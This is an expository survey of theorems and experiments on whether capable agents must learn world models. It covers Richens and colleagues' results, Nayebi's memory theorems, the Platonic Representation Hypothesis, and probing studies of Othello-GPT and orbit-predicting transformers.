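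### Adapting to a changed environment

The 2025 theorem varies the agent's goal while the environment stays the same. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, had already studied agents whose goal stays the same while the environment changes. The agent knows what has changed but can't practise under the new conditions. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To assess these patients well, the doctor needs to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

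*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* proves that, in almost all environments, an agent with low regret across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. This model covers every variable that influences the agent's success, including ones it can't observe. It records which variables affect which, and with what probabilities. The model is exact if the agent has no regret, and when regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* gives the intuition that the agent has to account for whatever directly affects its success, then whatever affects those things, and so on.

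The proof again relies on finding the point where the agent's choice switches. Without a forecast, the delivery drone should take the short route when the chance of a clear day is above 25%. Normally that chance is 80%. Suppose somebody creates artificial fog with probability q, and the drone knows q. The chance of a clear day becomes 0.8(1 − q), so the drone should switch to the long route when q passes about 69%. An observer who knows the drone's utilities and sees it switch there can calculate that the normal chance of a clear day is 80%.

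Changes can also reveal the direction of cause and effect. If a sensor at the depot turns on a warning lamp in fog, records of fog and lamplight alone can't show which one causes the other. But if an engineer turns the lamp on by hand and tells the drone, the drone should choose its route as if the lamp were off. If it took the long route instead, it would be acting as if the lamp caused fog.

A drone could do without this causal information if it only had to pursue new goals in its usual environment. Knowing how often fog and lamplight occur together and how they change from one step to the next would be enough. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

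The 2024 theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every relevant variable, which is a demanding condition for any real system. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its success. A drone's route has no effect on fog, but a robot that moves tools around a factory violates this assumption. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents that do affect their environments.

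### Whether "contains" means more than "implies"

The 2025 paper proves that the policy determines the transition probabilities within a certain margin. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that the proof doesn't show whether the agent uses a world model to plan. The paper also appeared in conference proceedings as *General agents need world models*, a title that suggests more than the proof establishes, namely that agents use their models.

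An agent could achieve all the goals in the proof as often as possible by looking up its moves in a table, without predicting anything. The experiment's environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. The table would need 100,000 entries to list the correct first move for each transition and each of 50 values of k, and another 400 to give a route from every state to every other. It would still contain the transition probabilities, since anyone could read them off from the places where its entries switch from "right" to "left".

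Here, a policy "contains" a world model if the right procedure could extract one from it. Researchers don't agree on how to use the term "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that range from video generators to learned simulators, and adds that even a policy can be viewed as containing a model implicitly.

The conclusion is still much stronger than a representation theorem's. Savage's theorem lets us attribute probabilities to an agent whose choices are consistent, but those probabilities may have nothing to do with the real environment. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds in its environment, which ties the probabilities to that environment. Their result also improves on Conant and Ashby's, since a policy that always takes the same action could not satisfy it.

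The range of goals makes the conclusion so strong. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows how little the policy of an agent with only one goal reveals about its environment. When an agent gets rewards for being in certain states, its optimal policy contains n log m bits of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m is the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, far too few to specify 2,000 probabilities accurately. An explainer by the same researchers, *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, describes even this result as "a long way" from showing that the information inside the agent is organised as a world model.

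The number of possible goals grows so quickly with depth that no physical system could store a table with a separate answer for each one. An agent that handled all of them would have to calculate its answers from something more compact, and a model of the environment is an obvious candidate. But this argument relies on limited memory, as Wentworth's did, and is not part of the theorem. Researchers have to examine a particular network's internal activations to find out how it stores information about its environment.

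In a summary for general readers, also titled *General agents need world models*, the researchers write that there is "no capability without understanding". This is true of the agents in the theorem if "understanding" just means having the information, but by that definition the lookup table would also understand its environment. Myopic agents, however, can be perfectly capable within their own class of goals without an accurate model.

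### How far language-model agents meet the assumptions

The theorem holds for any architecture, but whether it applies to an actual language-model agent depends on the environment and on what the agent can do.

*How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes such an agent as choosing each action at random from a probability distribution, based on the latest observation and a limited number of earlier turns. Cifuentes's extensions help with the randomness, and also with the missing observations when goals are defined by true states. The assumption that the agent can return to any state is a bigger problem. A language model can't unsend an email or make a customer forget a conversation, so it can't make fifty attempts from the same starting point. Websites and customers also change over time, which violates the assumption of fixed probabilities. A simulated environment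 that researchers can reset would avoid both problems.

The goals in the proof are also unusual, because the agent has to commit itself before it tries anything. A coding agent normally runs a program, reads the error message and tries again. If it has plenty of time and its mistakes do little harm, it can succeed this way without knowing much about the program in advance. METR's time horizons therefore do not show that language models satisfy the theorem's main assumption, that the agent achieves a minimum success rate, relative to the best possible policy, on every goal of a certain kind.

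Even if an agent meets that requirement, the information might not be in the neural network. A language model could use a manual or a simulator to find the chance of landing. The theorem would then show only that the whole system, including the manual or simulator, contains the information.

The most detailed criticism concerns uneven abilities. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that no realistic agent can maintain one failure rate across all goals. They proved that if goals can be arbitrarily deep, any imperfect agent of a certain type will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on at least one goal. This doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, which sets a maximum depth. Their proof also covers only deterministic agents whose choices depend solely on the goal and the current state. If the goal's description stays the same throughout, such an agent can't follow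 the instruction "turn left at the depot, then come back and turn right", because it will always turn the same way there. We can therefore infer little from the proof about agents with memory, which Richens and colleagues allow.

Lu and colleagues' more general point is persuasive without that proof, because an agent's world model can be accurate for one part of its environment and inaccurate for another. They trained agents in a maze with 625 cells. When they put a key and a door in places that an agent's model represented accurately, the agent consistently collected the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper in places where the model had failed their accuracy test, the agent often got stuck in loops.

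They therefore test one transition at a time. If an agent does well enough on goals that depend only on a particular transition, its policy must reflect that transition's probability accurately. Researchers need the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to run the test, so they can use it to check what an agent has learned but not to discover unknown facts about the environment. This limits the test's value for one use that Richens and colleagues hope for, which is to extract models of environments that people don't yet understand and use them to check an agent's plans.

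The original method needs a complete list of states and a separate series of questions for each transition, though it doesn't need the true probabilities. The maze has almost two million possible transitions. Lu and colleagues also proved that where an agent performs badly, there is a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would look competent. Fitting a model to an agent's behaviour is therefore unreliable for the tasks the agent is bad at.

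Researchers could feasibly test a language model with a text-based game that has a few dozen states. They could keep the rules out of the prompt, let the language model play for a while, and then ask it to choose between pairs of alternatives like the drone's. If its choices yielded an accurate model of the game, it would have the information that the theorem requires of general agents. If they did not, the theorem would imply that the language model could not reliably achieve all of those goals. The experiment can therefore show how general an agent is within the game, but it can't refute the theorem.

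## Memory, modularity and shared representations under partial information

Richens and colleagues' theorem applies only to agents that reach a minimum success rate on every goal of a certain kind, and assumes that they always see the state of their environment. Aran Nayebi, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, relaxed both conditions in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. His theorems require only good average performance over a set of tests, and most of them cover agents that see only part of their environment and have to remember the rest. His tests for these agents concern only what the agent will observe, whereas Cifuentes had dealt with missing observations by defining goals in terms of the true state.

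### From regret to wrong bets

Each test offers the agent two bets. Suppose someone asks the delivery drone whether it would find the landing pad on the hospital roof free if it flew there. The drone reports "yes" or "no", flies there, and passes if its report was right. The report has no effect on the environment. Formally, a test consists of a sequence of actions and a set of possible observations, and the agent bets on whether those actions will lead to an observation in the set.

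Let p be the chance that the pad is free, given everything the drone has observed and done so far. The margin, m, is the distance between p and 50%, so the better bet succeeds with probability ½ + m. The drone may choose its bet partly at random, and w is the probability that it places the worse one. Its regret, δ, is the fraction of the best possible success rate that it loses:

δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

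If p is 75%, the margin is 0.25 and the fraction on the right is 2/3. A drone that places the worse bet 30% of the time passes 60% of such tests, while the best policy passes 75%. The drone's pass rate is a fifth lower than the best possible rate, since 0.3 × 2/3 = 1/5.

Wrong bets produce more regret when the margin is larger. If the drone's average regret over all tests is 0.05, the probability it places on wrong bets in tests with a margin of at least 0.25, averaged over all tests, is at most 0.05 ÷ (2/3), or 0.075, because each such bet produces regret of at least 2/3.

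This average counts every test with a smaller margin as zero. If half of the tests have a margin of 0.25 or more, the inequality allows the drone to get up to 15% of those wrong. If fewer than 7.5% of the tests have a margin that large, the drone could get all of them wrong. The inequality barely constrains near-ties, because always making the worse bet at a margin of 0.01 produces a regret of only 0.04.

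Nayebi concludes that good performance selects for a predictive world model, in a minimal sense of the term. But this conclusion is close to the premise, because the tests are themselves predictions, and an agent that does well at predictive bets rarely makes clearly wrong ones. To apply the result to a drone that only delivers parcels, we must also assume that its deliveries depend on such bets. A drone with time to try one roof after another may not need to predict which pad is free.

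He also applied the inequality to fully observed environments, using the bets from the 2025 proof, in which an agent turns left to bet on at most k successes and right to bet on more. Low average regret limits the average error of the transition probabilities that an observer can recover from the agent's choices. However, an agent can have low average regret even if its choices contain no information about the environment. For example, in an environment with 20 states, each action might always lead to the same next state and never to the other 19. An agent that always turns left wins every bet about those 19 states and loses nearly every bet about the remaining one, so its average regret is just under 0.05.

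### Why exact probabilities need graded bets

The best bet shows only whether an event is more likely than not. In the 2025 proof, an observer could get around this by asking about many attempts at the same landing, but that isn't always possible when part of the environment is hidden. Suppose a sealed parcel contains either a vase or a lamp, and the chance of a vase is 60% in one environment and 90% in another. Opening the parcel again gives the same result, so every test about it has the same best bet in both environments. An observer therefore can't tell 60% from 90%, even from a perfect bettor's answers. Nayebi proved in general that simple bets can leave the probabilities undetermined in this way.

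His solution is to replace one of the two bets with a lottery that has a known chance of winning. The agent should bet on the vase when a vase is more likely than a lottery win. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. A perfect bettor prefers the vase to six of them if the chance of a vase is 60%, and to nine if it is 90%. The share of lotteries the agent turns down is the estimate of that chance. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem obtains utilities in a similar way, from the gamble at which an agent's choice switches.

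For K lotteries and an average regret of δ, the average squared error of these estimates is at most

2δ + 1/(4K²)

With ten lotteries and a regret of 0.05, the bound is 0.1025, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.32. This guarantee is weak, because always answering 50% would give a typical error of 0.29 if the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Reducing the regret to 0.005 lowers the bound to 0.0125, or a typical error of about 0.11.

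The method needs no access to an agent's internals and no list of the environment's states, so Nayebi suggests it could work on frontier AI agents in open-ended settings. A researcher could interrupt a language model partway through a task and offer it a series of such bets. The model's answers would reveal its predictions about the events it bet on, but not how it would revise those predictions after a new observation. Recovering the rules of revision requires further assumptions, including that the rules are linear, and Nayebi expects these assumptions to hold only in restricted settings that researchers can reset.

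### The memory theorem

Suppose the drone sees a crane on the hospital roof on Monday and a clear roof on Tuesday. Each day it then returns to the depot, where it sees the same closed door. The chance that the pad is free is 20% on Monday and 80% on Tuesday.

If the drone's memory is in the same state on both days, it must bet "free" with the same probability, q. It is wrong with probability q on Monday and 1 − q on Tuesday, so its average chance of betting wrong is one half, whatever q is. Both margins are above 0.25, so each wrong bet gives a regret of at least 2/3, and the average regret over the two days is at least 1/3.

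Nayebi's memory theorem generalises this to random pairs of histories that end in the same observation. If the average regret is 0.05, the probability that a random pair calls for opposite confident bets on a random test and the memory also treats the two histories as the same is at most 0.05 ÷ (1/3), or 0.15. The memory may merge histories that no test distinguishes. If only 20% of the combinations of pair and test call for opposite confident bets, the memory could still merge the histories in up to three-quarters of those combinations.

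The key assumption is that the tests often require such distinctions. The paper treats necessity as relative to the tasks tested, so a drone that is only asked about the weather has no need to remember cranes. The paper also notes that its results are informative only if enough of the tests have clear answers, some "yes" and others "no".

Unlike Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem, this result tolerates mistakes and does not penalise storage, so the memory doesn't have to resemble a set of beliefs, although the paper calls it "belief-like". A complete video recording of both flights would satisfy the theorem, as would the full text of a conversation that still fits in a language model's context window. The theorem is more informative when an agent has to continue from its own short notes, because the notes must then preserve the distinctions that later tasks require.

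### Modules, regimes and emotion

The first corollary concerns what Nayebi calls informational modularity. Suppose 80% of the drone's tests are about landing pads and 20% are about its battery. The memory theorem applies to each block of tests separately, with the limit on harmful merging divided by the block's share of the tests. At an average regret of 0.05, the limit is 0.15 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.19, for landing pads and 0.15 ÷ 0.2, or 0.75, for the battery. As regret approaches zero, the drone must make the necessary distinctions in both blocks.

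The system could hold all the information in one tangled memory, without separate components for pads and batteries. The bound follows from the assumption that each block contains enough tests with opposite confident answers. The proof never uses the fact that the blocks are about different subjects, so someone could sort the tests into two piles at random and derive the same kind of bound for each pile. The corollary therefore gives no reason to expect modules in the usual sense, such as parts of a network that engineers could inspect or remove independently.

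The second corollary is about regimes, meaning hidden conditions that change which answers are right. Suppose the city usually approves flights but refuses most of them during festivals. If the drone sees the same depot door in either case, its memory has to register whether there is a festival. The corollary relies on the change of regime reversing a confident bet. If festivals only reduced the chance of approval from 90% to 70%, the drone could ignore them and still place the best simple bet every time. The proof again applies the memory theorem, this time to histories from different regimes.

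The published abstract describes these regime-tracking variables as "resembling functional primitives of emotion". In the paper, Nayebi compares them to bodily and emotional states that influence an animal's behaviour, attention and learning across many tasks. He adds that this is a claim about functional organisation, not about what an agent feels.

Comparing this memory to a mood, even only in function, is an interpretation and not part of the theorem. The corollary requires the memory to differ between regimes when a test depends on the difference. It doesn't require one variable to influence many tasks, to affect attention or learning, or to track whether things are going well or badly for the agent. A calendar entry that reads "festival today" would satisfy it. An agent whose tasks all changed together might well develop something like a mood, but that would need separate evidence.

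### When two agents must have equivalent memories

The last corollary gives conditions under which two agents must end up with equivalent memories. Both must have regret approaching zero on the same tests. Each must also be minimal, storing only distinctions that affect its confident bets. And whenever two histories differ in any confident bet, some test must call for opposite confident bets. Under these conditions, each agent's memory states can be translated into the other's without loss.

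The corollary depends heavily on minimality. Without it, one drone could keep a full video recording and another a two-word note, and both could answer every test perfectly, even though nobody could reconstruct the video from the note. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee minimality, so the corollary doesn't directly predict that real networks will converge.

The last condition also excludes some ordinary cases of doubt. If the chance of a free pad is 80% after one history and 60% after another, only the first bet counts as confident at a margin of 0.25. The condition then fails unless a different test separates the two histories.

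Equivalence is a weak notion here too. Suppose one drone labels four situations 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another labels the same situations 3, 1, 4 and 2. Their memories are equivalent, even though situations with neighbouring labels in the first drone can have distant labels in the second.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Nayebi suggests that the corollary could explain evidence that different neural networks learn similar representations. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes from an input, such as an image or a sentence. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data converge towards a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

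*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the original test, which used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision network processed the images and a language model processed the captions. For each item, the researchers found the ten other items with the closest representations in each network, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. If the lists shared two of their ten items, the score was 0.2. More capable language models had higher average scores.

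Koepke and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Schnaus and colleagues that seemed to support the hypothesis. It matches images with text without any paired examples, though its tests used small, restricted sets of images. They also cite two 2025 studies that found networks that behaved alike but had different internal representations. Such networks are compatible with Nayebi's corollary if at least one of them stores more than it needs.

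Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can score higher on similarity for reasons unrelated to learning. Representations with more numbers per item can look similar by chance when there are few items. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, and since researchers usually report the best pair, the top score is more likely to be high by chance. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions to pair them at random, measured the similarity that remained, and rescaled the real scores accordingly.

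After this correction, the correlation between language ability and a common global measure of similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between language ability and nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

Koepke and colleagues doubted that even the neighbours converge in detail. A small collection may contain few vehicles similar to the car in a photograph, so a vision network and a language model have the same ones as neighbours. In a larger collection, the vision network's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers expanded the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between images and text among ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs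 of vision networks and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62. The overlap between images and text remained stable only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, which indicates agreement about broad categories. Recent language models also fell short of the original trend when the researchers measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge.

Two later papers disagree about how to interpret these results. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) linked all the items in each network by the shortest possible set of connections, and found that these connections also became more alike as models grew. They took this as evidence that models converge globally on which items are related, though not on the distances between them. But in *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found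 that about 88% of the shared connections joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so they mostly repeat the local evidence. They also showed that correcting the best score over all layers can remove a trend. When they compared language models at a fixed depth, the global trend kept its direction after correction, so they consider global convergence an open question.

Similarity can also come from a shared architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average similarity of 0.864 for networks with random, untrained weights and 0.612 for trained ones. The untrained networks had learned nothing about reality, so a high score alone is poor evidence that two models have learned the same facts.

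None of these studies tests Nayebi's corollary directly. Two memories could translate perfectly into each other even if states that are close together in one are far apart in the other, so low overlap between neighbourhoods would not refute the corollary. It also requires both agents to face the same tests, whereas predicting text and recognising images require different distinctions, such as pose for one and the make of a car for the other. Agreement on broad categories with disagreement on details is roughly what we should expect if the distinctions an agent must represent depend on its task.

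### Different inputs, the same prediction task

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the corollary's conditions. The researchers trained networks to predict what would happen next in five simulated environments, such as a maze and a task that involves pushing an object. Each predictor received images through a different vision network, which they kept fixed. Four were versions of DINOv2, and the others were SigLIP, MAE and ResNet. ResNet is an older, convolutional design, and the rest are transformers. They then compared each predictor with the one that planned best, which used the smallest DINOv2.

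During training, the predictors that used SigLIP and MAE generally came to resemble this reference more closely, but the one that used ResNet did not. The ResNet predictor also planned poorly, succeeding 26% and 30% of the time in two of the environments, so it did not meet the corollary's requirement of low regret. But competence does not fully explain the difference in resemblance. In the simple maze, the ResNet predictor succeeded 76% of the time and the three larger DINOv2 predictors between 72% and 74%, yet those three resembled the reference far more.

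Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, and trained only small adapters to translate between them. This is a better test of the corollary than neighbour overlap, because it asks whether a translation exists. The success rates of the combined planners included:

| First half | Second half | Simple maze | Environment with a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
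| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |

Translation worked well in the maze and partly in the harder environment, except when MAE supplied the first half. Li and colleagues suggest that an adapter can't supply information that the first half lacks. But MAE's complete predictor succeeded 56% of the time in the same environment, so its first half must have contained enough information for that. Either the small adapter failed to learn the translation, or DINOv2's second half needed something that MAE's did not.

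The predictors all had the same transformer architecture, and only the vision networks differed. The experiment is therefore some evidence that a shared task makes representations more compatible, but it can't show that this would happen between predictors with different architectures.

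## Tests for world models inside transformers

Richens and colleagues recovered world models from agents' choices, without looking inside the agents. To find out what a particular network has learned, researchers study its activations or retrain it on new tasks. Some of these studies find world models in small transformers, and others find none in transformers that predict almost perfectly. These results seem to conflict, but the studies often look for different things.

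A network that tracks a spacecraft might represent the spacecraft's current state, meaning its position and speed. It might predict the effect of an action, such as firing the engine for ten seconds. It might also contain the law behind those predictions, Newton's law of gravitation. A speedometer represents part of a car's state but predicts nothing, and a large table of past engine burns could predict the effect of the next one without containing any law. The theorem about general agents concerns only prediction, so it does not guarantee that an agent has found the underlying law.

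### Board positions and hidden states

In the board game Othello, each move flips any lines of the opponent's discs that it traps. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of the squares played in each game, without showing it the board or the rules. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the model learned to output moves that were nearly always legal, which raised the question of whether it tracked the board.

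Li's team looked for the board with probes, which are small models trained to predict something, such as what is on a given square, from a network's activations. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), the original probes were 88% to 98% accurate, but linear ones, which can only add up activations with fixed weights, reached 76% to 79%. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes were more accurate when they predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white.

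A probe could achieve high accuracy without taking flips into account, by guessing much of the board from the list of moves. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore used as a baseline a board on which no disc ever flips. If this baseline were 90% accurate, for example, a probe with 95% accuracy would close half of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. The linear probe for "mine or theirs" reached 99% and closed 92% of the gap, so Othello-GPT's activations reflect the flips. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) adds that, in earlier studies, the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to compute the legal moves.

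This is good evidence that a transformer can represent the current state without being designed to. The theorems about memory would lead us to expect less, because a transformer can look back at the whole list of moves and does not have to store a board.

Often the state is hidden, and a system can at best assign a probability to each possibility. Suppose a log records whether each parcel sent by the delivery drone's short route arrived. Parcels arrive 90% of the time in clear weather and 50% of the time in fog. The log leaves out the weather, which stays the same from one day to the next 80% of the time. If clear weather and fog start out equally likely and the first parcel is lost, the chance that the day was clear falls to 17%, and the chance that the next day will be clear is 30%. Researchers call this running probability a belief state, and predicting the log as well as possible requires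 keeping track of it.

In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on symbols from artificial sources of this kind, known as hidden Markov models. Linear probes could read the belief state from the transformers' activations after each symbol. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that the artificial source generated all their training data, so the result does not show that language models do anything similar with English.

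*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) answers part of this objection by testing ordinary pretrained language models on long sequences from hidden Markov models. After 15,000 symbols, linear probes recovered the belief states better than controls that used shuffled or random beliefs. The models had therefore learned to track a hidden state from the prompt alone, although the sequences were still artificial.

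Belief states are harder to find in ordinary text, where nobody knows the hidden states in advance. With three hidden states, the possible beliefs fill a triangle whose corners represent certainty, so researchers can search a model's activations for such shapes. But *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that several separate features can also form a triangle if each covers a different part of it, even when the model doesn't represent any mixture of possibilities.

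### How a network extrapolates

A probe can show that a network has some information, but not whether the network will use it when learning something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this, called the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate in one way when the data would allow several. To have a world model in the paper's sense, a network must predict what will happen next and also extrapolate according to the true state.

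In their simplest case, an agent starts at the first of five positions on a line and can move right, move left or stay put. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both leave it at the second position, so a network that thinks in terms of positions should treat them alike. The test has five steps:

1. Train a network to predict the next move in long sequences.
2. Invent a new task by assigning 0 or 1 to each position at random.
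3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples of this task, then record its answers for other sequences.
4. Repeat this for 100 random tasks.
5. Check how consistently sequences that end in the same position get the same answer, and how often sequences that end in different positions get different answers.

A score of 1 is perfect on either check, and 0 means that the answers carry no information about the state. The researchers ran the same test on Othello, with whole boards in place of positions. They compared transformers with designs that carry a running memory from one step to the next, including the older LSTM and the newer Mamba. Each cell below gives the score without the training in step 1, then with it:

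| Network | Line: same position | Line: different positions | Othello: same board | Othello: different boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |

After step 1, every network's top prediction was a legal move 100% of the time on the line and over 99% of the time in Othello. But learning to predict Othello moves did not make the transformer more likely to treat the same board consistently, and it became worse at telling boards apart.

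The transformer was worse at telling apart different Othello boards that allow exactly the same next moves, scoring 0.46 on such pairs and 0.63 on other pairs. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. They conclude that the networks recover only enough of the board to determine which moves can come next.

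The Othello-GPT probe results are compatible with these results, because a board can be readable from a network's activations even if fine-tuning makes use of something else. The score for telling boards apart is also hard to interpret. Because the labels are random, two boards that differ by one disc are as likely to have different labels as two that have little in common. An Othello expert who had seen 100 labelled boards might reasonably guess that similar boards have similar labels, and would score lower as a result. But the expert would always give the same answer for the same board, so the low consistency scores are better evidence that the networks relied on something other than the board.

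On more natural tasks, the original training helped a lot. When transformers learned to report which player had more discs, their accuracy was 96% with the original training and 75% without it. Learning to predict legal moves had evidently taught them something reusable about the board.

On the line task, the transformer did worse than every design with a running memory. This fits Wentworth's repaired version of the good regulator theorem, because the limited storage in those designs favors discarding the details of how the agent reached a position.

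These low scores don't contradict the theorem about general agents, because the theorem covers agents that can achieve a wide range of goals, and these networks had learned to predict legal moves.

### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

The same paper's best-known experiment is about planets. Kepler described their orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would go. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that applies far beyond planets. The force between a star and a planet with masses m₁ and m₂, a distance r apart, is

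F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a transformer that had learned to predict orbits would have an inductive bias towards Newton's law.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions, with each coordinate expressed as one of 7,000 bins. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousand times smaller than that of a forecast that the planets never move.

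The researchers then fine-tuned this network to output forces. When they gave it 1% of the true values for our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which leaves out distance. For comparison, the researchers tried a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and copied its answers from the two most similar training examples. The search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions all five times.

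Vafa and colleagues say the transformer behaves as if it had built a different law for each sample. But symbolic regression returns a formula even when the numbers are mostly noise, so the safer conclusion is only that the transformer's predictions do not follow Newton's law.

Orbits also reveal little about a planet's mass, which the force depends on. Light and heavy planets follow almost the same path around a much heavier star, so a network that only predicts paths doesn't need to represent mass. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data, so the network only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

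In a smaller experiment, three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received a planet's positions and ten force values, without being told that the values were forces. Their estimates of the missing values were mostly poor, though Newton's law must appear many times in their training text. A model can evidently have a law available and fail to apply it when the prompt doesn't name it.

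The orbit transformer predicts what will happen next very accurately, so it comes close to having an excellent world model in Richens and colleagues' sense. It lacks the law governing the orbits, but their theorem does not guarantee that. The theorem does not strictly apply anyway, since the transformer takes no actions and pursues no goals. The 2024 theorem about adapting to changed environments would be more relevant if the network had to guide a spacecraft and cope with, say, a star suddenly losing half its mass, because it would then need to know how mass affects motion.

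### Two ways to predict the same orbit

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the missing law to three features of the transformer's design.

One is the use of bins. A transformer starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear map from these lists to the real coordinates had an R² of only 0.86. As a result, a circular orbit turned into four blurry clouds, which makes it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force that depends on the distance squared. In small experiments with simple waves, the map's quality depended on the number of bins, V, and the amount of training data, D:

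1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

To double the number of bins without making the map worse, a developer would therefore need about 2.2 times as much data.

Supplying the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids this problem but makes long forecasts unstable. A network that predicts many steps ahead uses its own predictions as input, and small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the star or flew away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to past positions during training, so the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins at every training set size tested, but the network still did not represent forces precisely.

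The last feature was the context length, meaning how many past positions the network can see. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws imply that

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) · Δt²

where r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration due to gravity. Two positions and the acceleration are therefore enough to find the next position. A network that sees only two positions has to work out the acceleration or something equivalent, whereas one that sees 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Linear probes found this difference in the activations. Their R² scores were:

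| What the probe looked for | Network that sees 2 positions | Network that sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the planet | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size, shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer context made more accurate forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. But for an undisturbed planet, a perfect ellipse and a perfect force calculation give the same answer, so even flawless predictions would not reveal which method a system uses. In this experiment, the architecture determined the method. A theorem that holds for every architecture can therefore establish only what both networks have in common, which is the information needed to predict the next position. The experiment also counts against the strong claim that capable networks converge on one representation, since these two learned different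 methods for the same task from the same kind of data.

The difference would matter if something disturbed the planet. After a collision, a network that uses two positions would soon be using only new ones, while a network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would still be using outdated ones for a long time. Liu and colleagues speculate that a system needs the underlying mechanism to handle situations far outside its training data.

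Liu and colleagues' Newtonian result also depends on simplified data, in which every star pulls equally strongly at a given distance, so a planet's acceleration depends only on its position. The stars in Vafa and colleagues' data had different masses. Two positions would reveal a planet's velocity but not the strength of its star's pull, so a network would need at least three. And because Liu and colleagues found the forces with linear probes, their result does not show that the network would use Newton's law to extrapolate, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested.

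### Partial world models

A world model can be useful even if it is accurate only in some situations. A delivery drone needs to know what happens when it lands on a flat roof, but not when it lands on a moving train. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, adapted the theorem about general agents to this case. They define an affordance as an action that reliably does what the agent intends in a given situation. They proved that if an agent is good at long tasks made up of such actions, its policy contains an accurate model of those actions, even if it doesn't model other actions accurately.

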